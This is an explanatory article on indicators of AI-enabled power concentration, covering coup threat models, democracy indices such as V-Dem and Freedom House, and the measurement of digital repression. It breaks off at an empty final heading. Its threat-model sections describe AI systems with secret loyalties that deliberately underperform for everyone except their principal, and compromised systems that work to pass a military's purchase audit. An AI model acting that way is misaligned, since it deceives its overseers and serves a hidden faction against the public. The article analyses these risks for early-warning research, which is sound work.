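# Indicators and early warning signs of AI-enabled power concentration

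## What is being measured, and what makes a sign an early warning

Power concentration means that one actor or a small group holds a growing share of the ability to secure outcomes against resistance. Researchers who study the effects of artificial intelligence worry that AI could concentrate power much further than monarchs, juntas and monopolists have, because software and robots may take over the work of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far. To notice such a shift in time, observers rely on indicators, which are observable quantities or events that track something nobody can observe directly. An indicator is an early warning sign if it changes early enough for someone to act before the harm is complete.

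Power is already unequal, though many people still hold some of it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion live in electoral democracies. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The present is therefore still far from rule by a handful of people, and observers will disagree about how close a society has come to it.

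### What counts as extreme concentration

The definition of power above follows Stead and Hobbs (2026), who borrow it from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define the extreme case as one in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over facts and knowledge).

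A scenario has to satisfy all three parts of this definition. First, the actor must acquire power through AI, perhaps by having better models than anyone else or by controlling chips and data centres. A developer could also gain power through market structure, by selling its AI to everyone while keeping almost all of the economic gain. Second, the actor must use that power to disempower most people, for instance through surveillance and targeted repression, or by dictating terms to governments that cannot run without its services. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched. Stead and Hobbs describe leaders who no longer need the generals and ministers who could once have removed them, populations whose labour no longer gives them leverage, and AI systems that preserve a leader's values after the leader's death.

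*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that doing so also requires explaining how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

Because the definition includes irreversibility, a warning would be useless by the time anyone could confirm the extreme case. Indicators can only track the parts of that case as they develop.

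### Why AI changes what to watch

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can stall, and workers can strike and stop paying taxes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, starts from this dependence. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where officers took power in a coup but later handed it back to a more democratic government because so much of society would not cooperate and they could not run the country alone. Davidson suggested that with sufficiently powerful AI, they might have replaced the people who refused.

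*Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 LessWrong forum overview with the same title as the 80,000 Hours profile, points out that nobody designed these frictions. Societies inherited them from a time when there was no other way to get the work done, so no law protects them as such. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that states and economies have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that competition could gradually remove that need without anyone plotting it.

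Observers of a regime have traditionally asked about the mood of the army, the unity of the elite and the public's willingness to strike. Those questions still matter, but anyone who relies on them alone assumes that the regime cannot replace these people. Observers now also need to check whether that is true, and who gives instructions to any AI systems that replace them.

Forethought names three risk factors, and each should leave some trace.

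The first is singular loyalty, in which leaders replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a president deploys AI across the executive branch with orders to put presidential directives first and with only minimal checks for legality. The observable consequence is a written rule, in a contract or a system specification, that ranks a leader's instructions relative to the law or leaves unclear which prevails.

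A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. It is designed to show very little, but Forethought notes that such a system might help its principal fully while deliberately underperforming for everyone else, and testers could in principle detect that gap by sending identical requests under different identities. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) made this type of comparison for another purpose in *PowerBench*. They sent 24 language models requests for help in gaining or removing power, swapped the nationalities of the people involved, and counted refusals. The models refused somewhat less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when asked to help Americans take power from others. A loyalty to one unknown individual would be much harder to find this way, because the tester would have to guess whom to impersonate.

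The last factor is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials control capabilities that nobody else has, in areas such as cyber offence or weapons design. One sign would be a growing delay between a developer's internal use of a model and its public release. Forethought observed in April 2025 that the delay was already months long, and that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

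Forethought also wrote that all three factors depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that month. That judgement is now twenty months old, a long time in this field, so it is not a reliable description of the present.

### Capacity, intent, use and checks

An indicator of power concentration can track four things, which are often confused. Capacity is what an actor could do, intent is what it means to do, and use is what it has done with that capacity. The fourth is the weakening of checks, meaning the people and institutions that could stop the actor.

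The United States military has had the physical means to overthrow the government since 1945, and its weapons have improved in every decade, but it has never staged a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, loyal to the Constitution, and confident that their colleagues feel the same. Their readiness to refuse is therefore a better indicator of risk than firepower, which would have given a false alarm every year for eighty years. If robots replace a large part of the force, firepower may barely change, but this check will disappear unless someone builds it into the machines. Davidson noted that current law might well permit robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

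The size of an actor's share of a military force is also a poor guide to whether it could seize power. Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers expect them to, so a minority can win if it looks like a majority. Davidson thought that secret control of about 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

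Capacity is also a poor guide to a state's regime type. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that enable authoritarian practice, such as mass data integration and the merging of administrative with military infrastructure, do not correspond closely to regime type. These features do not require especially advanced AI, so anyone who tracks only the most capable models will miss some of them.

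*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a single score for how AI redistributes power. The score would cover only the power an actor exercises, not the capacities it has but hasn't used. That is a sensible choice for holding companies to account, but it is less suited to early warning, because actors acquire capacities before they use them.

An intent to seize power would be the earliest warning sign, but observers mostly cannot see it, and its absence offers limited reassurance. Forethought argues that heads of state and AI executives have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI systems even without a plan to seize power, and those systems would still be there if someone later formed one. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may never be a plan.

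The remaining thing to measure is checks on power, where history helps most. Davidson's main case is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. In such executive coups, the leader packs courts and legislatures with loyalists and changes the law to give the executive more power. These steps are mostly public, but it is hard to say which one was decisive.

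### Leading signs, and the time left to act

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes along with it or afterwards. The same sign can be either, depending on the outcome. For example, a purge of judges lags a leader's decision to remove constraints but leads the entrenchment that may follow, so it can still serve as a warning.

An indicator also needs to be valid, meaning that it tracks what it is supposed to track, and reliable, meaning that repeated measurements, or measurements by different people, give about the same result. In PowerBench, human annotators labelled 60 model responses as refusals or not. Their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge matched the majority label in 88% of cases. This is decent reliability for a measure of refusal, but agreement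 among annotators cannot show whether refusals of single written requests are a valid indicator of who will gain power from AI.

Measures of power have often had poor validity. *The AI Power Disparity Index* lists three common mistakes identified by the political scientist David Baldwin: starting from an incomplete idea of power, reducing it to one number, and equating it with resources such as money. The third is the easiest to make with AI, because chips and revenue are much easier to measure than obedience.

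How early a warning must come depends on when reversal stops being practical. If investigators need three months to confirm a sign and a legislature then needs nine months to respond, the sign must appear at least a year before that point. A sign that appears later is in practice a lagging indicator, even if it comes long before the final harm.

In Ghana that point had not arrived even after the coup, since the officers still needed everyone else. But if a new ruler can use AI to replace striking workers, and then the coup's own supporters, the last practical moment to act may come before the seizure of power. It may come even earlier if AI systems have secret loyalties. Forethought describes a chain in which one generation of compromised systems inside an AI company builds the next, until a military buys the result. An audit at the time of purchase would be testing systems that had already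 put extensive effort into passing it. In that case, the useful signs appear inside the company, where outsiders see least, possibly years before the purchase.

### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to place power concentration among other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk could cause in the following five years.

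"Power centralization" ranked fourth of 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8), and 11% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose it, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

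The fourth-place ranking means little because the top five risks lie within 0.05 points of one another. The drop from 18% to 11% is more interesting, because experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce some neighbouring risks by more. The figure for competitive dynamics between developers, for example, fell from 16.6% to 7%. One participant's explanation was that the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. The study is therefore fair evidence that specialists take the problem seriously and expect it to be hard to reduce.

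The survey is much weaker evidence about how likely a seizure of power is. The definition the experts saw covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality." Someone who expects AI to widen income gaps and someone who expects a coup could both have given it a high rating. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or authoritarian lock-in, and Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent. Their respondents were specialists without a forecasting record, 79% of them from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The survey also captures opinion at only one point in time. If someone repeated it, it could become an indicator, but only of expert opinion.

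*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of roughly 23% that a group of under 25 people gains control of humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence is built before the century ends and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. Most of the risk comes from routes involving heads of government, while routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%. By the author's own account, the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The 23% and the 18% describe different events over different periods, so their similarity does not corroborate either estimate.

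### The missing precedent

None of these numbers can be tested against a full case of AI-enabled power concentration, because there has never been one. Saeri and colleagues write that estimates for this risk are so hard to calibrate because it lacks historical base rates (how often an event happens in a given period across all comparable cases). Martorell and colleagues call the work on people who use AI to seek power "largely theoretical". *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile, says there is not yet a consensus way of thinking about the subject. Without cases, nobody can check whether an indicator would have given warning, or count its false alarms. Existing lists of proposed AI warning signs have the same weakness.

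Only theory and analogy remain, but analogy has some value. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* concludes that the list of risk factors the United Nations uses to anticipate mass atrocities is still useful, but needs revision now that surveillance technology helps perpetrators track their targets. Research on coups and democratic decline is probably also still useful but in need of similar revision.

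But the analogy is weakest on the most important point, which is whether rulers still need people's cooperation. Every past coup and slide into autocracy happened in a state that needed people to run it, so mass refusal always constrained rulers. A model fitted to those cases will be too optimistic if AI has removed that constraint. Signs that courts and legislatures are losing their independence are therefore better supported, because observers can compare them with Venezuela and similar cases. Signs that AI is replacing people who could refuse to cooperate are supported only by an argument, but observers can use them to test it. The argument requires AI to take over posts in armies, ministries and AI companies whose holders could once refuse, so it would count against the argument if people kept those posts while AI grew more capable.

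## Expert-coded democracy indices

An expert-coded democracy index is a score built from the structured judgements of country specialists. Political scientists use these indices to track checks on power that official statistics don't cover. No statistical office counts, for example, how often a legislature declines to investigate a president or how many journalists drop a story out of fear. The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), hosted by the University of Gothenburg. Its dataset covers more than 600 attributes of political life in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, and over 4,200 experts have contributed to it. This coverage makes it the best source on past slides into autocracy.

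### From answers to a score

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that V-Dem asks each expert narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, rather than asking for a rating of democracy as a whole. The possible answers form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without assuming equal distances between them, and each has a written definition. On whether a national election was free and fair, for example, 0 means that the official results had almost nothing to do with the will of the people, and 4 means that whatever went wrong was mostly unintentional and made no significant difference.

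Between five and ten experts usually answer each question for a given country and year, and they often disagree. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng put the typical spread (one standard deviation) at 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one point on a scale from 0 to 4.

V-Dem combines its experts' answers using a Bayesian item-response model, which treats the real conditions as a hidden quantity and each answer as an imperfect report of it. The model estimates where each expert draws the line between one grade and the next, so one expert's 2 and another's 3 can point to the same conditions. With a simple average, a country's score would depend on whether its experts happened to be strict or lenient. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings rise when their colleagues' ratings fall. It produces a best estimate with a credible interval, a range that contains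 the true value with a stated probability if the model is right. The interval is usually wider when experts disagree more, and V-Dem carries this uncertainty through every later step.

The last step is aggregation. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five parts: suffrage, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. The first two are matters of record, while each of the others combines six to nine expert-coded questions. V-Dem combines the five parts once by multiplication and once by addition, then averages the two results. Multiplication prevents strong parts from making up for a very weak one. If four parts were 0.9 and the fifth were 0.3, their simple average would be 0.78 but their product only about 0.2.

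The Liberal Democracy Index, the project's main measure, combines this electoral index with a second one that measures limits on government: legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and equality before the law together with individual liberties. Both indices run from 0 to 1.

Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that if all of a country's experts become stricter at the same time, their answers still agree with one another, and the model probably cannot distinguish the change from a real decline. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well, hoping this will make their standards more consistent.

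### When a fall counts as a decline

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses different thresholds for indicators, component indices and countries. A single indicator has declined substantially if it has fallen by at least 0.5 points, on a scale that runs from 0 to 4 for most questions, and the old and new intervals do not overlap. A component index, such as freedom of expression, must fall by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, also without overlap. A country is autocratizing, meaning that its democratic qualities are in substantial and sustained decline from any starting point, if annual falls of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1 within several years.

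The country rule limits false alarms but delays detection. Ten countries joined the list with the data for 2025. V-Dem dates the start of Croatia's decline to 2013 and Cambodia's to 2016, but neither had qualified before. Part of the delay may come from revisions, since V-Dem re-estimates its entire dataset every year. V-Dem's watchlist of countries near the threshold gave a year's warning for four of the ten.

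By this rule, Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries and 18 democratizing ones at the end of 2025. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies while still declining.

The report also concludes that the average person's level of democracy is back to its 1978 level. In a commentary printed in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say some of the report's conclusions are overstated. They stand by the data but object to weighting countries by population, which lets India and the United States drive the trend. They also consider the start and end dates for episodes partly arbitrary. When they gave every country equal weight, the average Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. In 175 of 179 countries, the one-year change was not statistically significant.

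### The United States in 2025

The two camps agree on the American case. The country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell 24% in a single year, from 0.75 to 0.57, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls in any country since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the self-coup of Tunisia's president.

Legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one-third, though it is 29%. The score on the underlying question about executive oversight fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, more than three times the drop that counts as substantial. They take this to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. They also note that the president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor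 matters. Over the same two years, freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 and judicial constraints from 0.90 to 0.84.

The electoral components held steady in 2025, so anyone tracking only elections would have seen no change in American democracy. This is partly because V-Dem's experts reassess most election questions only in election years, and the 2025 values repeat those for 2024. Experts will rate the November 2026 midterms in the next round, and if V-Dem keeps to its usual calendar, it will publish the results in about March 2027.

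The global data provide better evidence that component scores can give a warning before elections do. Freedom of expression deteriorated in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, while clean elections deteriorated in 22. Among countries that still hold elections, the four principal investigators found that election quality had been flat on average over the past decade, while freedom of expression and freedom to organise had dropped. This is the usual pattern of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office, mostly by formally legal steps. A military coup is unlikely to follow this sequence because it may cancel elections overnight.

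Freedom House, an American non-profit, provides a separate assessment using a simpler method. Its analysts score each country out of 100 on a checklist of political rights and civil liberties, and settle the scores by consensus, whereas V-Dem uses a model. The consensus scores do not show how much the analysts initially disagreed. Knutsen and colleagues also repeat an older criticism that the checklist lacks a clearly specified concept of democracy and contains redundant items. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 54 countries deteriorated and 35 improved. The United States fell 3 points to 81, its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

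That is a fall of less than 4%, compared with 24% on V-Dem's index. Both organisations point to a weaker Congress and a more assertive executive, so they broadly agree about what happened but differ over how much it should lower the score. A warning set to trigger at a 10% fall would have been triggered only by V-Dem's index.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Little and Meng challenge V-Dem's ratings over a bias that its model can miss. They argue that news coverage of democratic decline has grown, and that experts who keep reading about Hungary and Russia may begin to rate other countries more harshly. Little and Meng therefore used facts that take little judgement to record.

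If leaders around the world were successfully undermining democracy, incumbents should be losing fewer elections. Little and Meng found that ruling parties and individual leaders have lost office at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Constitutional limits on executives have held steady or grown slightly since the end of the Cold War, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail since the early 2000s but fewer killed. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela but dispute that there is a global trend.

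Knutsen and colleagues reply that these indicators capture something different, because elected leaders now concentrate power mainly by weakening courts, media and civil society, and less through blatant electoral fraud. Little and Meng's combined objective index correlates moderately with V-Dem's (0.56) among countries that V-Dem scores below 0.4 on electoral democracy, but only weakly (0.16) among more democratic countries, where an early warning would be most useful. Knutsen and colleagues also point out that general pessimism would have to affect most of a country's experts, on many unrelated questions, to move the index much. Little and Meng had suspected that many of the worried coders were based in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), answering for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, says that most of its analysts work elsewhere.

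In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable data to predict the existing democracy indices. The predicted scores show at most a modest decline in democracy, which starts later than in some of the original indices. Freedom House's recent scores fit the observable data particularly badly.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to the replies, Little and Meng accept that objective data on elections show only part of the picture. But they ask why leaders who have weakened rights and the press are not staying in power longer. They suggest that voters may be punishing these leaders. Another possibility is that the effect on elections takes years to appear, in which case falling scores for courts and media are an early warning. But subjective scores would also fall while elections stayed the same if experts had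 only become more pessimistic, so the earliest signs are also the hardest to verify.

### An experiment on the coders

V-Dem researchers have since tested the suspicion on their own experts. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of the 1,681 eligible experts, about 20%. Of these, 88% believed democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who saw more global decline also tended to see more in the country they specialize in, but the correlation alone cannot show which belief influences the other.

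The researchers randomly varied the order of the survey questions, so that about half of the experts had to think about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), these experts gave an average rating of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others. The difference of 0.04 was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02). The survey also asked about local restaurants, a topic with no plausible link to democracy. There the same priming lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference.

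Marquardt and colleagues conclude that a gloomy thought can affect experts' views of other local matters but not of their own subject. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the interval for democracy easily includes a fall of 0.08. The experiment therefore does not show that experts resist priming better on democracy than on restaurants. The order of two questions is also a weak influence compared with years of headlines, especially on people who mostly believed in global decline already. And the experts gave a quick overall impression, which is not how they produce V-Dem ratings.

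A second analysis, of the actual ratings, found that experts who were more pessimistic about global trends had lowered their own country's scores somewhat more between 2012 and 2023, but their view of that country predicted the change better. The researchers then simulated a pool of experts as optimistic about global trends as the real one is pessimistic. With that pool, the median change in liberal-democracy ratings was 0.04 instead of -0.03, on a scale from -1 to 1.

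Expert pessimism of that size could not explain the American fall of 0.18 in one year. It could distort claims about the global average, which has dropped only from 0.41 to 0.37 since 2012, although ratings and index scores are not strictly comparable.

The study's authors are far from neutral. V-Dem's institute published the paper, two of its authors are V-Dem principal investigators, and most of them had signed the reply to Little and Meng. However, they preregistered most of their analyses (though not the simulation) and took comments on the design from Little and Meng. The experts who responded did not differ clearly from those who did not in how they had rated liberal democracy.

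*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) looked for bias in ratings of American democracy. Little and Meng report that the study found no evidence that experts with more interest in the coding were more pessimistic. But comparing experts with one another would not reveal whether the whole profession had raised its standards over time.

### How well the indices suit AI-enabled concentration

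The first problem with expert-coded indices is that they are slow. V-Dem published its data for 2025 in March 2026, so a purge in January 2026 would not appear in the index for about fourteen months. Nord and colleagues cite research showing that most countries that reverse a democratic decline do so around the end of the first electoral cycle. In a four-year term, an annual index provides about three readings before the next vote. That pace was tolerable when autocratization took a decade, as it did in India and Türkiye, but it is a serious problem if AI shortens the process.

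Event data, which log individual incidents such as the dismissal of a judge, could fill some of the gap. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion, 2025) recommends them for tracking erosion and resistance to it, but cautions that they are hard to combine into scores that can be compared across countries.

A more basic limitation is that V-Dem and Freedom House rate countries and territories, not companies. If a few executives kept the most capable AI models for themselves, a risk factor that Forethought describes, every country's score could stay the same unless this changed how some government treated its courts, press or voters.

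The indices also contain little about whether people or machines do the state's work. The fifteen expert surveys that Marquardt and colleagues list cover subjects such as the executive, the judiciary, parties and civil society, but none is devoted to automation in armies or ministries. V-Dem's survey on digital society and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* report deal with the internet and digital repression rather than automation of the state's work.

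Nord and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 300,000 US federal employees left the government in 2025, and the country's score for rigorous and impartial public administration fell. Experts can use that score to record that the civil service has become less impartial, but not whether the vacant posts stayed empty, went to loyalists or had their work taken over by software. That largely determines whether anyone in those posts could still refuse an order.

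A country's score could even rise as power becomes more concentrated. An AI system that handled every tax file or benefit claim by the same rule might look more rigorous and impartial than the officials it replaced, and experts might reasonably raise their ratings. But the leader who controlled the system's instructions would depend less on other people than before.

V-Dem could address part of this by adding a question about how far a government has automated its ministries and armed forces, and who instructs the systems. It already has the experts, rating scales and statistical model to do this. But country specialists know their courts and newspapers from long observation, and few would know what software a defence ministry has bought or who can give that software instructions.

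## Surveys, network tests and purchase records on digital repression

Digital repression is a state's use of digital tools to monitor, censor, manipulate or punish its opponents. It matters for power concentration because a ruler who can find and isolate opponents by computer needs fewer informers and police officers. Researchers observe it by surveying experts, testing networks and reading government purchase records. Surveys and network tests work best for censorship, which people notice. Monitoring is harder to observe because its targets usually don't know about it.

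### What the Digital Repression Index contains

The Digital Society Project surveys V-Dem's country experts about the politics of the internet and uses V-Dem's statistical model to turn their answers into scores. Its data now cover 2000 to 2025. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, uses these data to build the Digital Repression Index. The current release, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (January 2026), covers 2004 to 2024. It has separate scores for repression in practice and for the capacity to repress.

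The practice score combines eight variables. Four concern censorship: filtering of political websites, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns and the removal of political posts. Two cover false information that the government and the political parties spread within the country. The other two are the likelihood of arrest for political posts and the extent of government monitoring of social media. The capacity score combines four variables: whether the government could block websites, whether it could cut internet connections, how well it can defend itself against cyberattacks, and whether it has the staff and resources to enforce its laws on online content.

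Feldstein combines the variables by factor analysis, which assumes that they move together because they share a hidden cause. In its simplest form, the method fits the equation x = λf + e for each variable, where x is a country's value on that variable in a given year, f is its hidden level of repression, λ (the loading) is how closely the variable follows f, and e is the part of x that f doesn't explain. Variables that correlate strongly with the rest have high loadings and count for more in the final score.

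The weights therefore reflect correlation rather than harm. This works well for governments that monitor, block and arrest together. But if a government watched everyone and blocked nothing, much of its monitoring would count as unexplained variation in the model. With equal weights on all eight variables, a country that went from no monitoring to total monitoring would move only an eighth of the scale. A ruler with capable AI might well choose to monitor without blocking, since AI could pick out a few organisers and everyone else's internet could be left alone.

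The question wordings in Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues' *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (2026) show that none of the four capacity variables measures AI surveillance. The cyberattack question is about defence, so a democracy that protects itself well against hackers gets a higher score for its capacity to repress. Buying a national facial-recognition system would not raise a government's score. The index's only question on monitoring is among the practice variables, and it covers only political content on social media, not street cameras, phone spyware or merged government databases. The survey also asks how much personal data the law lets the government access, but Feldstein's index does not use the answers.

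Even the monitoring question is hard to answer well. Its five grades run from almost no surveillance of political content to surveillance of virtually all content on social media. A specialist can check whether a website is blocked by trying to open it, but has to infer the extent of monitoring from leaks, arrests and officials' boasts, which may come long after the monitoring began.

Comparisons using the index also require care. Mechkova and colleagues advise against using point estimates based on three or fewer experts, which mostly affects small countries, and add that estimates can shift slightly between releases as experts join or leave. Feldstein has also changed how the index is calculated. The 2022 release, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)*, adjusted five of the variables for how many people use social media, but the instructions for the 2026 release do not mention this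 step. It is therefore best to study trends using the whole series from one release. The series stops at 2024, so the index is nearly two years behind events.

### Freedom on the Net and its missing countries

Freedom House publishes a more current assessment, the annual report *Freedom on the Net*, which scores countries out of 100 on 21 questions, with up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for limits on content and 40 for users' rights. Higher scores mean more freedom. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that internet freedom declined in 16 of 38 countries between June 2025 and May 2026 and improved in 8. Freedom House counts this as the sixteenth consecutive year of global decline.

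The year before, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72 countries, of which 27 declined and 17 improved. Freedom House then paused its coverage of 34 of them. With only 38 countries left, the number of declining countries fell from 27 to 16, while their share rose from 38% to 42%. Neither change shows whether internet freedom improved or worsened worldwide, because Freedom House picked the 38 to include a range of regions, regimes and types of internet control, not at random. Among the original 72, the number of declining countries could be anything from 16 to 50, depending on how many of the 34 uncovered countries declined.

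A fairer comparison would use only the 38 countries that appear in both editions. It still could not go back far, because the scoring process has changed too. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, outside researchers used to draft each country's report and scores and then defend them at regional meetings. For the 2025 edition, staff did the scoring and consulted independent experts on the scores of most countries. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition again relied on staff-written summaries, with experts consulted on only some countries.

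These changes happened because the Trump administration cut United States government funding, which had paid for much of the project for years. Whatever the motive, a government that the report rates was able to shrink the report. The 2026 edition's funders include the Dutch foreign ministry and Google.

### What an unchanged score can hide

The United States scored 73 in 2026, the same as in 2025. Yet Vesteinsson describes extensive federal surveillance of online activists mobilising against immigration agents in Minnesota, and prosecutions of online journalists who covered the protests. In Tennessee, police jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

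The score did not move partly because it measures a level. The country had lost three points in the previous edition because of growing restrictions on civic space, and Vesteinsson says those restrictions persisted. A restriction that stays in place does not lower the score a second time. Someone who watched only for changes in the score would have concluded that nothing had happened.

The question on state surveillance of the internet is worth 6 points out of 100. One of its nine sub-questions is about whether the state uses AI for surveillance without proper oversight, but the sub-questions have no points and only guide the person who sets the score. A government could therefore adopt AI surveillance on a large scale and lose a point or two, which an improvement elsewhere could cancel out.

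Countries near the bottom of the scale have few points left to lose. Iran's score fell only from 13 to 9, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026), in the year when the authorities killed thousands of protesters and imposed the longest nationwide shutdown that *Freedom on the Net* has recorded. The United States lost just one point less in 2025. The total score is therefore a poor trigger for a warning, and the scores on single questions are more useful. For example, of the 21 questions, the one on manipulation of online information had the most consistent global decline in scores over the fifteen years to 2025.

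### How network tests find blocking

Technical tests do not depend on anyone's opinion. The best-known project is the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit whose free app lets volunteers test their internet connections. For each website on a list, its main test looks up the site's numerical address, connects to the server and requests the page, as a browser would. A control server on another network requests the same page. OONI records an anomaly if a step fails for the volunteer but works for the control server, or if the two get different pages.

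An anomaly can occur without censorship, because websites break and many send different pages to visitors from different countries. OONI treats blocking as confirmed only when it recognises the censor's work, such as a known government notice in place of the page. The step that failed can also indicate how a site was blocked. A false address suggests tampering with the address lookup, while a connection that breaks off as soon as the site's name appears suggests filtering equipment at the internet provider.

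OONI publishes its results quickly and openly, so it can reveal a newly blocked newspaper months before an annual survey does. But it can only test sites on its lists, and only from places where volunteers are willing to run the app, which can be dangerous in the most repressive countries. During a complete internet shutdown, the app cannot send any results.

### How observers count shutdowns

Internet shutdowns first drew international attention after Egypt and Libya restricted access in 2011, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat*. Researchers can detect a large shutdown from abroad because the country's networks vanish from the routing tables that direct internet traffic, its machines stop answering test signals, and its traffic to popular services collapses. A cut cable, a power failure or a bombed exchange can look much the same. Campaign groups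 such as Access Now, which publishes an annual count of shutdowns, therefore use news reports, local contacts and official orders to establish whether an outage was deliberate.

The count also depends on what qualifies as one shutdown. Kenya's government cut connections for about seven hours during protests in June 2024. Iran's government imposed one shutdown of 20 days in January 2026 and another of about 88 days that began in February. Counting events gives one shutdown for Kenya and two for Iran. A better measure would multiply duration by the number of people affected, although this is difficult for local restrictions such as the months of disruption in parts of Nigeria's Zamfara State.

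The Digital Society Project has the same problem, because it asks experts how often a government shuts down the internet. An expert who took the question literally would grade two shutdowns in a year as "a few occasions", the second-best of five grades, even if they lasted 108 days in total. Few experts would do that for Iran, but they may well differ over how much weight to give duration.

### Why monitoring escapes both

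A network test detects problems with a connection. It does not detect when a government only copies the traffic, because the page still arrives intact and from the right address. Shutdown counts also miss this monitoring, because everyone stays online.

By May 2026, telecommunications companies in Iran were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which gave access to the global internet at five times the usual price. Vesteinsson reports that subscribers had to consent to surveillance by the authorities. A volunteer testing websites on such a connection would probably have found many of them open. By that measure internet freedom had improved, even though the state could now identify the people who most wanted to reach the outside world and had their consent to monitor them.

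In Kyrgyzstan, a July 2025 decree required every internet provider to route its international traffic through one state-run company. This makes surveillance and censorship easy, but tests for blocked websites can't detect the arrangement until the state blocks something. Other monitoring doesn't use the network. Serbian authorities, for example, used technology from the company Cellebrite to search the phones of journalists and activists.

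Technical researchers can sometimes find monitoring by other means. In 2026, the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian online services were checking whether their users had VPNs, which hide traffic and get around censorship. Researchers have to investigate each service separately, and these investigations can't show what happens to the data once it reaches a government server.

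### Purchase records and the "AI-tocracy" study

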